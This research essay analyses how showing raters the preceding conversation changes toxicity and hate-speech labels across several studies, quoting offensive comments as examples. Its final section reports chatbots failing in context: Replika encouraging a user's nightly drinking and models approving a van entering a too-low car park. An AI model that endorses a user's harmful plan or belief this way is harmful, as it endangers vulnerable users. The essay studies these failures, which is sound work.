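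The remaining difference is mostly due to how many messages looked harmful in the first place. The verdict on a message that nobody would ever call harmful can't change, so adding such messages to a sample lowers the rate of changed verdicts. A fairer comparison includes only the messages that at least one of the two panels called harmful. The last column of the table below gives the share of those messages on which the panels disagreed. Where the researchers published only totals, the table gives the range that the totals allow.

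| Study | Sample | Harmful in isolation | Harmful in context | Changed verdicts, all messages | Changed verdicts, messages either panel called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, paired | 250 random Wikipedia comments | 4.4% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 65% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, unpaired | 20,000 random Wikipedia comments | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.9–2.1% | 61–100% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | 18.4% | 10.0% | 8.4–28% | 46–100% |
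| Yu and colleagues, hate or not | 6,846 Reddit comments found through hate words | 25% | 28% | 21% | 57% |

On this measure, the paired Wikipedia study and the Reddit study give similar results, 65% and 57%, although their overall rates are 5.2% and 21%. The news comments may fit the same pattern. In the threads that Yue and Vance rebuilt from that collection, isolated raters called 7.6% of comments toxic. If the same was true of the comments that Xenos and colleagues studied, the 5.3% of verdicts that changed would be between 41% and 70% of the comments that either panel called toxic.

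The chance that a second panel will reject a harmful verdict from the first is lower than these percentages. On Reddit, 43% of the comments labelled hate in context were not labelled hate in isolation, and about 36% of those labelled hate in isolation were not labelled hate in context. In the paired Wikipedia study, the corresponding figures for toxic comments were 56% and 36%.

Much of this disagreement would happen even if both panels saw the same context. Two panels that agreed only as much as individual raters reportedly did, 0.7 on Wikipedia and 0.6 on Reddit, would disagree on about 45% of the messages that either called harmful. Context probably accounts for some of the gap between 45% and the observed 65% and 57%. It would account for more of the disagreement if a panel's combined verdicts are more reliable than those of individual raters.

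Hate-word sampling also raises the rate of changed verdicts in a way that base rates don't capture. Many parent comments in the Reddit sample contained a hate word, so the reply was often agreement, ridicule or protest, and raters needed the parent to tell which. A random parent comment on Wikipedia is more likely to be about a source or a heading. "A brick is more effective" would look neutral in most conversations, but it became hate in the Reddit data because it was a reply to the claim that a woman deserved to be hit in the face with a chair.

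Filtering out unreliable raters should reduce random changes in verdicts, so it can't easily explain why the Reddit study has the highest rate of change. It could have raised the rate only if the remaining raters in the two conditions had different standards.

These comparisons all use English text, and most show raters only one preceding message. The rates could differ in languages with other forms of address or insult, or for raters who know the community they are judging.

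### Whether the totals rise or fall

The studies differ on whether context makes messages look worse. Raters who saw the context found more toxicity on Wikipedia and less in news comments, and those in Menini and colleagues' study found less abuse in tweets. About 12% of the Reddit comments that Yu and colleagues collected were judged hateful only in context and 9% only without it, so the total rose by just 3 points although 21% of the verdicts changed. With roughly 820 changes to hateful and 620 the other way, the sign test statistic is about 27, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. But two groups of raters with slightly different standards could produce the same imbalance.

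The YouTube study by Ljubešić and colleagues is the comparison least exposed to that problem, because the same ten people labeled comments in both conditions. They judged 28.4% of comments unacceptable in context and 25.9% in isolation. The researchers report a p-value of about one in ten million from a chi-square test on the individual labels. That overstates the certainty, since each person supplied about 2,000 labels per round and each comment received two. The difference is also small, and the order of the rounds could have contributed to it. Still, each rater, strict or lenient, had the same weight in both conditions, so this is the best evidence that context can raise the overall rate of harmful labels.

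Researchers have sometimes misreported each other's results on whether context raises or lowers toxicity ratings. Xenos and colleagues write that their finding of lower toxicity in context is consistent with the earlier Wikipedia study, which found higher toxicity in context. Ljubešić and colleagues then cite both papers as evidence that context increases toxic labels, although Xenos and colleagues found a decrease. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) reports the disagreement correctly, contrasting the rise on Wikipedia with the fall in abusive labels on Twitter from 18% to 10%.

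## Why context excuses some messages and condemns others

Raters can learn from a parent message what a reply refers to, whose words it repeats, what provoked it and whether its author is serious. Any of these facts can make the reply look better or worse. So whether raters find more or less harm when they see the context depends partly on which messages the researchers collected.

Researchers usually publish examples in which the verdict changed a lot, so these examples show how context can change a verdict but not how often it does. For the examples from news comments, only about five people rated each comment in context, so a single rater can change the result by about 20 percentage points.

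### How context makes a message look better

Raters who see a message alone often take swearing as hostility, but people also swear when they joke with each other. One Twitter user rehearsed an angry phone call about an unanswered email, swearing twice. Another replied, "I'm fucking hanging up now." Menini and colleagues point out that the reply looks like an aggressive end to a call when read alone, but like a joke after the first tweet.

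Raters can also miss irony when they read a reply without the comment it answers. In the news comments that Xenos and colleagues studied, one person argued that bakers take an active part in making a cake, whereas petrol station owners just let customers fill their own tanks. Someone replied that an attendant who had to pump petrol for a gay man "should be able to refuse that, right?" Of the raters who saw only the reply, 60% called it toxic, probably because it reads like a proposal to refuse service to gay men. None of the raters who saw both comments did. They could see that the second writer was following the baker argument to a conclusion the first might not like.

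A reply can also repeat or spell out words that its writer doesn't endorse. On Wikipedia, an editor worried that people might misinterpret a flame on top of a gay pride emblem. Someone replied, "interpreted in what manner? Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" In the study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the panel that saw only this reply labelled it toxic, while the panel that also saw the editor's comment did not.

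Sometimes the parent comment shows who started a quarrel. One news commenter advised another to find out some facts "before calling someone else ignorant". Of the raters who saw only this reply, 80% called it toxic, compared with only 20% of those who also read the parent comment, which ended by saying sorry for the other person's ignorance.

Counter-speech is especially easy to mistake for hate, because people who condemn a hateful message often insult its author or repeat its terms. *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos, 2021), an earlier version of the study of news comments, gives an example. A commenter complained that "they" had ruined the environment in their own country and were now coming here. Someone replied, "Do all Chinese look alike to you?" and accused the commenter of bigotry. Context lowered the share of raters who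 called the reply toxic from 70% to zero.

In Reddit data from Yu and colleagues, about one in six comments that raters called hate when they saw the comment alone were judged counter-hate when raters also saw the parent comment. Nearly half of the comments that context cleared of hate became counter-hate, and the rest became neutral. Among replies that were hate or counter-hate in context, swearing in the parent was associated with counter-hate, while swearing in the reply was associated with hate. A rater who sees only the reply can't tell whether the parent contained swearing. Of the comments that contained a word from the researchers' hate list, 19% were counter-hate in context.

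### How context makes a message look worse

Many replies leave out the person or group they are about. "A brick is more effective" is neutral until raters learn from the parent that the brick is for a woman's face. Such gaps also affect automatic systems. Yu and colleagues compared a classifier that saw only the target with a similar one that also saw the parent, and examined the errors that only the first made. In 48% of them, the target lacked information that the parent supplied. Another 19% involved sarcasm or irony.

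The brick comment also agrees with a violent parent comment and goes further. Agreement alone may not be enough for a hate label. When one Reddit user swore about a woman "and her cronies", another answered, "I have lost all respect for her." Raters who saw both comments called the reply neutral, apparently because it contained no contempt of its own. The best classifier labeled it hate, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the agreement led to that label.

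Context can also expose a veiled insult. A Wikipedia editor asked what would happen if a user were a lesbian, and the reply was "Pigs Are People Too", followed by a pun on not having a clue. The panel that saw only the reply did not find it toxic, but the panel that also saw the question did, presumably because the reply seemed to compare lesbians to pigs. The writer may have meant something else, and two messages are not enough to tell.

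An opinion can start to look like an attack when raters learn whom the writer is answering. One news commenter argued from dictionaries and old laws that marriage had always meant a man and a woman, in reply to a comment defending the rights of same-sex couples. None of the raters who saw the reply alone called it toxic, but 60% of those who also saw the parent comment did. If ten raters saw the reply alone and five saw it in context, randomly shuffling their 15 votes would put all three toxic votes in the smaller group only about 2% of the time. The parent comment probably mattered, although the researchers picked this example from a large set, where a few such splits would occur by chance.

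The tone of a parent comment may also affect how raters see the reply. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), a reanalysis of existing datasets, concludes that a conversation's structure, topic and polarity (positive or negative tone) all influence toxicity labels. A possible example comes from a news discussion of abuse in Canada's residential schools for Indigenous children. Someone joked that the prime minister should also apologise for ruining the economy, and the reply asked what that had to do with the rape and abuse of children. The reply seems a fair rebuke, yet the share of raters who called it toxic rose from 30% without context to 60% with it. But with panels of ten and five raters, chance would produce a rise at least this large 29% of the time.

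### Swearing on Twitter

The best evidence about swearing comes from Menini and colleagues, whose raters called 18% of tweets abusive when they saw each tweet alone and 10% when they also saw its context. Both rounds used native English speakers from the same pool of workers, and one in every five tweets was a test item with a known answer.

According to *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, 1,070 of the 8,018 labels changed with context, 81% of them from toxic to non-toxic. Given the totals, 871 tweets were labeled abusive only in isolation and 199 only in context. So 13% of all labels changed, as did 64% of the labels on tweets that either panel called abusive. That 64% is close to the 65% for Wikipedia and 57% for Reddit.

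Changing the instructions had almost as large an effect as adding context. In the original project by Founta and colleagues, annotators labeled 1,931 of the same tweets (24%) hateful or abusive. That share was six percentage points lower in the new round without context, and adding context lowered it by another eight.

To see whether raters were reacting to swear words, Menini and colleagues checked each tweet against a list of profanities. They measured the association between profanity and abusive labels with the phi coefficient, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together:

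φ = (b − pa) / √(p(1 − p)a(1 − a))

The phi coefficient measures the correlation between profanity and abusive labels, using the share of tweets with profanity (p), the share labeled abusive (a), and the share with both (b). Phi was 0.77 when annotators saw tweets in isolation and 0.39 when they saw them in context.

Part of this drop is automatic, because phi cannot reach 1 unless p and a are equal, and context changed a but not p. We can still work out which tweets were affected. Menini and colleagues do not report p, but a phi of 0.77 with 18% of tweets abusive requires p to be between about 12% and 27%. The formula then gives these shares of abusive labels.

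| Share of tweets with profanity | With profanity, in isolation | With profanity, in context | Without profanity, in isolation | Without profanity, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 99% | 42% | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| 18% | 82% | 35% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 27% | 67% | 29% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

Whichever value is right, context more than halved the share of profane tweets labelled abusive and had little effect on the others. Profane tweets accounted for at least four-fifths of the net fall in abusive labels. This is strong evidence that raters treated swearing differently in context, but not that the swearing was always friendly. Menini and colleagues cite research showing that people who are close often swear without meaning offence, but they did not measure whether these users knew each other.

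They also report that longer threads led to fewer abusive labels. When shown in context, 12% of tweets with one earlier tweet were labeled abusive, compared with 6% of those with more than five earlier tweets. But tweets from long threads also looked less abusive in isolation.

| Earlier tweets | Tweets | Abusive in isolation | Abusive in context | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
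| 1 | 3,493 | 20.0% | 11.6% | 8.4 | 42% |
| 2–5 | 3,355 | 18.1% | 9.7% | 8.5 | 47% |
| 6 or more | 1,170 | 14.1% | 6.2% | 7.9 | 56% |

If context had reduced abusive labels by 42% in every group, the share in the longest threads would have been 8.2%. So more than half of the difference between 12% and 6% came from the tweets themselves. The extra messages may explain the rest, but nobody showed raters the same tweet with one earlier message and then with six.

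### What raters marked in removed Reddit comments

In their study of removed Reddit comments, Madhyastha and colleagues asked raters to point out what they found toxic. The comments came from 400 popular communities between October 2019 and October 2020. Moderators had not necessarily removed them for toxicity; a football forum, for example, might remove a comment just for discussing politics.

Raters first had to judge at least seven of eight practice examples correctly. They then decided whether each sample was toxic, meaning hurtful, derogatory or obscene enough to hurt someone physically or emotionally. They also rated their confidence and said whether the sample was sarcastic. Those who called a sample toxic highlighted the words that made it toxic. In the context condition, they could mark the comment, the context (the title and image of the original post) or both as toxic.

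Across all 21,000 ratings, 33.5% were toxic in isolation and 37.9% in context. Madhyastha and colleagues conclude that context increases perceived toxicity. They call the difference significant but report p > 0.05, which would mean it was not significant.

The highlighted parts suggest instead that the rise came from the title and image making the whole post look worse. Raters marked only the comment in 57.2% of the toxic ratings, both the comment and the context in 24%, and only the context in 15.7%. They therefore found the comment itself toxic in 81.2% of the toxic ratings, or about 30.8% of all in-context ratings, which is slightly below the 33.5% in isolation. There is no sign that the title and image made raters harsher about the comments.

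Raters do not always excuse a message they find sarcastic. Every group found more sarcasm when shown the context, but the groups reacted to it differently. Among samples that left-leaning raters found sarcastic, the share rated toxic was 41% both with and without context. Among those that right-leaning raters found sarcastic, it fell from 32% without context to 10% with it. For women, who judged a different batch, it rose from 55% to 69%. Some people may hear sarcasm as a joke and others as contempt.

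Raters agreed less with each other when they saw the context in all three batches, which were grouped by politics, gender and age. Kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.20 in the gender batch and from 0.22 to 0.10 in the age batch, perhaps because an image and a title give people more to interpret.

### Why the studies disagree about direction

Context raised the number of toxic labels on Wikipedia but lowered the number of harmful labels on Twitter and in news comments. *Graphically Speaking* treats these conflicting results as a sign that context is complex and does not try to explain them.

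Menini and colleagues were surprised by the conflict between the Twitter and Wikipedia results and listed three differences that might explain it. The most plausible is the platform, which could matter because of what people write there, how researchers sampled it, or what users consider acceptable. The other two are that the Wikipedia raters saw only the parent comment and the title, and that the paired sample had only 250 comments. Neither explains the conflict well, because abusive labels on Twitter fell from 20% to 12% even when raters saw just one earlier tweet, and the rise on Wikipedia also appears in the sample of 20,000 comments.

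The amount of swearing is the best-supported explanation for the fall in harmful verdicts on Twitter. It may also help explain why they rose on Wikipedia. Raters can only clear a message that looked harmful in isolation, and very few Wikipedia comments did. The next table separates changes to a harmful verdict from changes to a harmless one.

| Study | Harmful in isolation | Share of those not harmful in context | Share of the rest harmful in context |
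|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, paired | 4.4% | 36% | 3.8% |
| Menini and colleagues | 18.4% | 59% | 3.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, hate or not | 25% | 36% | 16% |

Once raters saw the context, tweets that had looked abusive without it were about 20 times as likely to change label as tweets that had not. The total number labelled abusive fell only because enough tweets had looked abusive to begin with. If the same two rates applied elsewhere, context would raise the total on any platform where raters without context called less than about 5% of messages harmful. The Wikipedia samples, at 4.4% and 0.6%, are below that threshold, while the news comments, at roughly 7.6%, are above it.

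This calculation is only a rough guide, because some changes in both directions are ordinary disagreement. If chance explained half of the tweets that became abusive in context, and an equal number that changed the other way, the line would be at about 3%. The large Wikipedia sample would still be below it, but the small one would not. The fall in the news comments may also be partly due to the unequal panels.

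The share of harmful-looking messages can't be the whole explanation, because the total also rose on Reddit and in the YouTube study by Ljubešić and colleagues, where about a quarter of comments looked harmful in isolation. The rise on Reddit is probably due to the hate-word sampling, which gave many innocent-looking replies a hateful parent. Context changed the verdict to hateful for 16% of the Reddit comments that had not looked hateful, compared with 3% or 4% for the equivalent change in the other two studies.

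Sampling may have pushed the Twitter result in the opposite direction. When Menini and colleagues tried to retrieve the tweets that Founta and colleagues had labelled, they recovered about 39% of the abusive ones and 55% of the others. They suggest that users had deleted some tweets and Twitter had suspended some accounts. If the most hostile tweets were the most likely to disappear, the abusive-looking tweets that remained would include an unusually large share of jokes between friends. The published data are not enough to measure the size of this effect.

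Platform norms are a plausible explanation that nobody has tested. Wikipedia has a civility policy and discussion pages meant for work on articles, so mockery that passes on Twitter might seem out of place there. But the messages were labelled by paid crowd workers from outside these communities, who may not have known or applied local rules. Moderators had removed every comment in the study by Madhyastha and colleagues, yet when raters saw the comments in isolation, a majority judged only 28% of them toxic. To test the effect of norms, researchers could show the same exchange to two comparable panels, telling one that it came from Wikipedia and the other that it came from Twitter.

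## Whether the in-context verdict is the right one

Most researchers who compare the two kinds of verdict treat the in-context one as correct. Yu and colleagues call it the ground truth and collected isolated verdicts only for analysis. Pavlopoulos and colleagues write that some messages are mislabeled when raters lack context, and they tested all their classifiers against in-context labels, which they assumed were more reliable. Ljubešić and colleagues object that this assumption needs evidence, because extra reading might overload raters and make their labels worse.

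The case for in-context verdicts can be written out as an argument:

1. A verdict such as "hateful" is about what someone did by saying those words in that conversation.
2. A rater who sees the conversation knows more about what the person did.
3. Raters use the context they see.
4. So the in-context verdict is more accurate.

### Acts, words and audiences

Some rules ban words regardless of context. The operator of a children's game might block a slur even when a player quotes it to complain about it. Under that rule, the rater only has to check whether the word appears, and reading the conversation can only distract them.

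Most of the labels in the paired studies are about what the writer is doing, not just the words used. Yu and colleagues' definition of hate depends on the writer's aim, and they define counter-hate as a challenge to hate in another comment. A rater who can't see the other comment can only guess whether the reply challenges it. Founta and colleagues used a definition of abuse that mentions profanity, which is closer to a rule about words. So whether a rater is judging an act depends on the definition in the guidelines.

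Word bans also penalise members of a targeted group who reclaim a slur by using it among themselves. Seeing the conversation may not settle these cases either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that even people within one community will often disagree about text that contains slurs.

A harder objection is that a message can be shared without its context. Menini and colleagues give the example of a tweet about a university trustee who had said he was running out of sympathy for the victims of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach convicted of child sexual abuse. Someone replied, "Yeah. Those damn victims...they're the worst!" The reply mocks the trustee, but a survivor who saw only a screenshot of it could reasonably think it mocked the victims and be hurt.

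The usual answer is that posting the screenshot is a separate act, and a moderator should judge it by what its own readers can see. This works when somebody else removed the context, but less well when the platform itself shows replies on their own, in search results or a feed. Many of the original readers then see only the message, like a rater who is given it without context. If a label is meant to predict how readers will react, raters should see what those readers see, which is sometimes just the message.

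Context can also rule out one offence in a message without ruling out another. In a second example from Menini and colleagues, a Twitter user says he will stop calling women "bitches" some time next week, and another replies, "hell yeah bitches hate that shit". The researchers read the reply as a joke between people who are probably friends. That seems right about the friend, but the first tweet also shows that the insult refers to women in general. Two raters could both read the conversation carefully and give different answers if one was asked whether the reply abuses the first user and the other was asked whether it demeans women.

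### Whether the conversation biases raters

A hostile parent comment might make the reply look mild by contrast, or lead raters to take sides. Yu and colleagues limited the context to the parent comment, partly for this reason. They write that a full conversation is known to affect annotators' stance, citing *Changing Views* (Dutta, Das and Chakraborty, 2019), but that paper gives the claim little support. Dutta and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which chains of comments would persuade someone on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Three annotators marked claims and premises in 20 of the discussions, but they did not rate harm, and the researchers did not test whether reading the discussions changed the annotators' own opinions.

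There is better evidence that people are lenient towards someone who was provoked. *Study finds retaliatory incivility is judged less harshly than instigatory incivility* (Kara-Yakoubian, July 2026) describes five preregistered experiments by Merrick Osborne and colleagues with 848 participants in total. In one, Reddit users imagined an exchange between two regular contributors to a forum they cared about. The users were about seven times as likely to upvote a rude comment if it answered an equally rude one. In another, 240 people read emails between colleagues. They judged a rude reply less harshly than the rude email that provoked it, but still rated the reply as immoral and preferred a civil one.

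Whether this leniency is a bias depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Provocation is relevant to blame, but an insult may hurt just as much when its target started the quarrel. One man in the Reddit data wrote that the women he dealt with at work were stupid and full of hate, and someone replied that he might be an arsehole if they treated him like that. Raters called the reply hate when they saw it alone and counter-hate when they saw the comment it answered. The second label better describes what the writer was doing, but the reply is still an insult, and a rater who could only choose "toxic" or "not toxic" would have to decide whether the provocation excuses it.

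The evidence for a contrast effect is weak. In *Appraising Uncivil Comments in Online Political Discussions* (2022), an experiment with 611 people, participants read an uncivil comment after other uncivil comments, after civil ones or after none, and the preceding comments had only a limited influence. In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, a survey experiment with 1,884 people in the United States, a political attack seemed more uncivil when incivility was widespread in the election campaign around it, which is the opposite of a contrast effect.

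Side-taking is a more serious problem. Participants in the 2022 experiment were more likely to see aggressive motives in an uncivil writer who disagreed with them. Raters can often tell a writer's side from the message alone, so this bias also affects verdicts made without context, but a parent comment sometimes reveals a side that the reply does not. Researchers can limit the effect of this bias by balancing the political views of their panels. Withholding the conversation is a poor remedy, because a rater who sees no context still has to imagine one. The raters who condemned the reply about refusing to pump petrol for a gay man had apparently imagined a sincere speaker.

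Another way to test whether context improves raters' knowledge is to compare them with people who probably know more already. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked three members of a group and three outsiders whether each post about that group would be toxic to it. The posts covered eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. They were machine-written, and for each one the language model GPT-4o wrote a harmful and a benign conversation, each with a comment before the post and a follow-up after it.

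Context brought outsiders' verdicts closer to insiders' for posts about Asian and Black people, but it increased disagreement for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. If context simply supplied missing knowledge, it should have reduced disagreement. Insiders and outsiders read the same added comments, so insiders may have noticed implications that outsiders did not. This is a reason to doubt that every rater learns the same thing from a conversation, but the result is only suggestive. Real conversations may differ from GPT-4o's, agreement among raters was modest (alpha between 0.30 and 0.47, depending on the group), and everyone judged the posts alone first.

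### Whether raters read what they are shown

Raters who skip the context make it look less important than it is, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a share r of the in-context raters read the parent and the rest judge the target as if it were alone. The share of harmful votes is then

s(observed) = r × s(readers) + (1 − r) × s(isolated)

and the measured context sensitivity is r times the true value. If only half the raters read the parent, a true fall of 40 percentage points looks like a fall of 20.

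In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues saw raters ignore longer threads. A rater who ignores the thread in effect gives an isolated verdict, so these trials do not show that in-context verdicts are worse than isolated ones. In-context verdicts would be worse only if the extra reading left raters with less attention for the target, the overload that Ljubešić and colleagues mention.

Researchers can also make the context harder to skip. Yu and colleagues delayed the target's appearance and blocked anyone who submitted more than ten answers at an average of under five seconds each, half the time raters had needed in a pilot. The delay ensures that the parent was on the screen, but not that the rater read it. The check in *ToxiREX* (2026) is more informative because it shows how raters understood the comments they labelled toxic. Raters saw each comment in a reproduction of the Reddit discussion,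 and if they thought it toxic, they had to identify its main toxic implication. A rater who could not identify one could withdraw the label.

### The YouTube experiment

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the YouTube study by Ljubešić and colleagues. The same ten students labelled more than 10,000 comments from 100 discussions under videos about COVID-19, both with and without the conversation. Each student had already labelled about 52,000 comments in earlier projects with comparable guidelines, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the results. They sorted comments into four classes: acceptable, inappropriate (obscene or vulgar), offensive, and violent (inciting physical violence against a person or group).

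The researchers had no answer key, so they measured quality by how well the ten students agreed. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each student and the other nine, treating a confusion between acceptable and violent as worse than one between neighbouring classes.

| Comments | Median alpha in isolation | Median alpha in context | Students who agreed more in context | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
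| All | 0.582 | 0.617 | 8 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Opening comments | 0.607 | 0.617 | 7 of 10 | 0.084 |
| Replies | 0.548 | 0.600 | 8 of 10 | 0.014 |

Agreement rose by about 0.035 overall, and by more for replies. This is what we would expect if context helps by supplying missing information, since a reply usually depends more on what came before. Replies were also harder to label in both conditions, although they were longer on average than opening comments (177 characters versus 147).

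The p-values make the result look firmer than it is. The test treats the ten students' scores as independent, but they aren't, because a disagreement between two students lowers both their scores. A sign test on eight students out of ten would give a p-value of 0.11, and it also assumes independence. The researchers did not directly test whether the gain was larger for replies than for opening comments. The order of the rounds is less of a worry than usual because the isolated round came second, so practice should have raised its scores, although fatigue could have lowered them.

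Ljubešić and colleagues also conclude that isolated labelling misses hate speech, especially incitement to violence. The students labelled slightly more comments unacceptable in context. In 62 pairs of labels, the comment was labelled violent in context but acceptable in isolation, compared with 52 pairs where it was labelled violent in both rounds. But only 0.5% of labels in context and 0.4% in isolation were for violence, a difference of about 20 labels out of roughly 21,500 per round.

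Saying that isolated raters "missed" this material also assumes that the in-context label was correct. The counts would be the same if angry discussions led raters to see violence that wasn't there. Some examples do favour the in-context reading. One isolated rater labelled "Drink disinfectant. . ..the President swears by it!" as violent because it might encourage self-harm. The comment was obviously sarcastic in context, since it appeared on a progressive channel under a report that a member of the vice president's staff had tested positive.

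The in-context verdict is more doubtful in another example. Both in-context raters labelled "Take your country back my fellow citizens!" as violent, while the isolated raters split between violent and acceptable. The comment appeared on a right-wing populist channel, under a video about job losses, in what the researchers call a loaded and aggressive discussion. The writer may have been calling for violence or asking people to vote. Two raters who had just read the same angry thread could easily agree that the comment was violent without having any evidence for it.

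### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

If two raters make independent errors and each is right with probability a, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability a² + (1 − a)². When a is above one half, this probability rises with a, so agreement is a reasonable signal of accuracy. But the formula fails if the raters make the same errors for the same reason, such as being misled by the conversation they both read.

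Context can make raters agree more while making them less accurate. Suppose isolated raters are right 90% of the time and make independent errors, so any two of them agree on 82% of comments. If seeing the conversation raises their accuracy to 95% on nine comments in ten but leads them all to the same wrong verdict on the tenth, agreement rises to 91% while accuracy falls to 85.5%. Nothing suggests that the YouTube students were misled this often, but their agreement scores would not show it if they were. Ljubešić and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is far from a full measure of quality.

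Context does not consistently increase agreement among raters. Agreement was lower with context in the Wikipedia study and among the raters of removed Reddit comments. This does not show that context made those verdicts less accurate, because more information can make raters disagree by revealing that a message has two plausible readings. The agreement that Yu and colleagues report is not good evidence of accuracy either, because they removed raters until it reached 0.6.

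A stronger test would need a standard from outside the panels. Researchers could ask writers what they meant and recipients how they took it, then check which panel came closer to their answers. Writers may lie and recipients may misunderstand, but their errors would at least not come from the same reading of the thread as the panels' errors. None of the five paired studies did this. Panel labels also depend on small details of the task. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) relabelled tweets from the dataset by Davidson and colleagues using five versions of the labelling screen, and notes that there was no reason to consider the original labels more correct than the new ones.

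When a label depends on what the writer was doing, the argument for in-context verdicts is still stronger than the objections to it. Context can mislead raters or lead them to answer a different question, but none of the objections gives a general reason to think that raters understand a reply better when they have read less of the conversation.

### Errors that more raters cannot remove

If in-context verdicts are more accurate, hiding the conversation causes a systematic error, because everyone who sees the message alone lacks the same information. A larger panel dilutes random errors, such as those from a careless click or an unusually strict rater, but it does not remove this one.

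Let p be the chance that an isolated rater calls a message harmful, n the number of isolated raters, and δ the message's true context sensitivity. If the in-context share is correct, the expected squared error of the isolated share is

δ² + p(1 − p)/n

Hiring more raters shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

Adding raters can make a majority label more likely to be wrong. For example, 60% of raters who saw the reply about pumping petrol in isolation called it toxic. If 60% is the true rate for such raters and the reply is harmless, a panel of three will mislabel it 65% of the time, a panel of 25 about 85% and a panel of 101 about 98%. The larger panels would also look more reliable, because repeating the vote would more often give the same wrong label.

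This kind of error is large for only a few messages. Xenos and colleagues report that both panels unanimously found the vast majority of news comments non-toxic. The direction of the error also varies. If the in-context totals are right, isolated raters found too much abuse on Twitter and too little on YouTube, so no single adjustment to the threshold would correct both.

Menini and colleagues' panels labeled 1,472 tweets abusive when they saw them in isolation, but only 800 when they saw them in context. If the in-context labels are right, at least 672 of the 1,472 tweets were flagged wrongly, and the *precision* of the isolated labels, meaning the share of flagged tweets that really are abusive, is at most 54%.

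Precision would be 54% if the isolated panels had flagged every abusive tweet, but they missed some. According to the later reanalysis of these labels, 199 of the 800 abusive tweets were abusive only in context, so both panels called the other 601 abusive. On those counts, precision is 41%, and the isolated panels found 75% of the abusive tweets.

Some of these errors come from ordinary disagreement between raters rather than missing context. Three people decided each in-context label, and a second panel that also saw the context would have disagreed with some of their decisions. Suppose that 34% of the tweets each had a 30% chance of an abusive vote from any rater, and that raters all agreed on the rest. Pairs of raters would then agree about as often as the real pairs did (85.6%). If 10% of tweets were labelled abusive overall, a second panel would confirm only about 42% of the first panel's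 abusive labels. Ordinary disagreement could therefore explain why precision is 41% instead of 54%. It can't easily explain the 672 surplus flags, because panels of the same size from the same pool should err equally often in both directions.

A developer who trained a language model to avoid text like the 1,472 flagged tweets would mostly be training it not to swear, because the labels given without context closely followed profanity. The model would learn to avoid the joke about hanging up the phone along with real abuse, and probably also angry replies to bigots. It would learn much less about politely worded cruelty, such as the remark that a brick is more effective, because raters who see it without context find nothing wrong with it.

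If raters who saw messages without context also labelled the test set, a model that flags every swear word will score well on it, and the developer might not notice the problem. Menini and colleagues argue that classification with context is harder but closer to real use. A drop in the score after switching to in-context labels may therefore mean only that the old test was too easy.

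## Judging a chatbot's reply

People wrote most of the messages in the studies so far, and raters usually looked for insults or threats. Chatbots seldom insult anyone. Their replies do harm mainly by helping with a dangerous plan or confirming a damaging belief, and the plan or belief often appears only in the user's message.

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) gives the example of "I think so", which seems harmless until a rater learns that it answers a claim that all Black people are violent. Sun, Xu and colleagues list six ways an innocent-looking reply can be unsafe because of what came before it. The chatbot may offend the user, ignore signs that the user is at risk, give medical advice without being qualified, agree with something toxic, express a biased opinion or take sides on a sensitive topic. Only the offensive and biased replies resemble what moderators look for in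 online comments.

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) studied Replika, an app that acts as a friend or partner. They had a language model play nine vulnerable characters, including people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress, and collected 1,674 of the characters' messages with Replika's replies. GPT-5 labelled each reply as harmful or not. Their figures imply that GPT-5 labelled about 15% of the supportive replies harmful, compared with about 1% of the others.

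One character described drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, and Replika replied, "I'll support you and help you keep this going." The same reply would be appropriate if the character had taken up running. GPT-5 labelled 72% of supportive replies harmful when the character had just said they intended to do something risky, but only 14% when the character had expressed a harmful belief.

### Four units of judgement

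Tests of chatbots label four things. A *prompt* is one message from the user, a *reply* is what the model writes back, an *exchange* is the two together, and a *conversation* is a series of exchanges. The verdict can depend on which of these the judge considers. The following example is adapted from *DailySafe* (2026), a test of whether models notice everyday dangers over several messages.

A driver mentions to a chatbot that their van is 2.26 metres high. Several messages later, the driver asks whether they can use a car park with 2.10 metres of headroom, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, that should work."

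| Unit | What the judge sees | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question about the car park | Harmless, because it is an ordinary question |
| Reply | "Yes, that should work" | None, because the judge doesn't know what should work |
| Exchange | The question and the reply | Probably safe, because most cars are lower than 2.10 metres |
| Conversation | The height of the van as well | Unsafe, because the van will hit the ceiling |

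If the driver had given the height as 2.00 metres, only the verdict on the conversation would change. *DailySafe* made this kind of edit in 60 cases, leaving the final request the same, and had four models answer each version three times. GPT-6 Sol went along with the user's plan in 17% of trials when the danger was present and in 85% when the edit had removed it. The other three models did so in 3% to 12% of trials with the danger and 71% to 84% without it. The experiment measured how models answer, not how raters judge the answers. But if the right answer depends on an earlier message, a rater needs to read that message to tell a good answer from a bad one.

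A rater who reads a whole conversation may have to label only the last reply or the conversation as a whole. The choice hardly matters in the van example, but it matters more when a chatbot gives one bad reply in a long and otherwise careful conversation, or when each reply goes slightly further than the one before.

### Requests in a described setting

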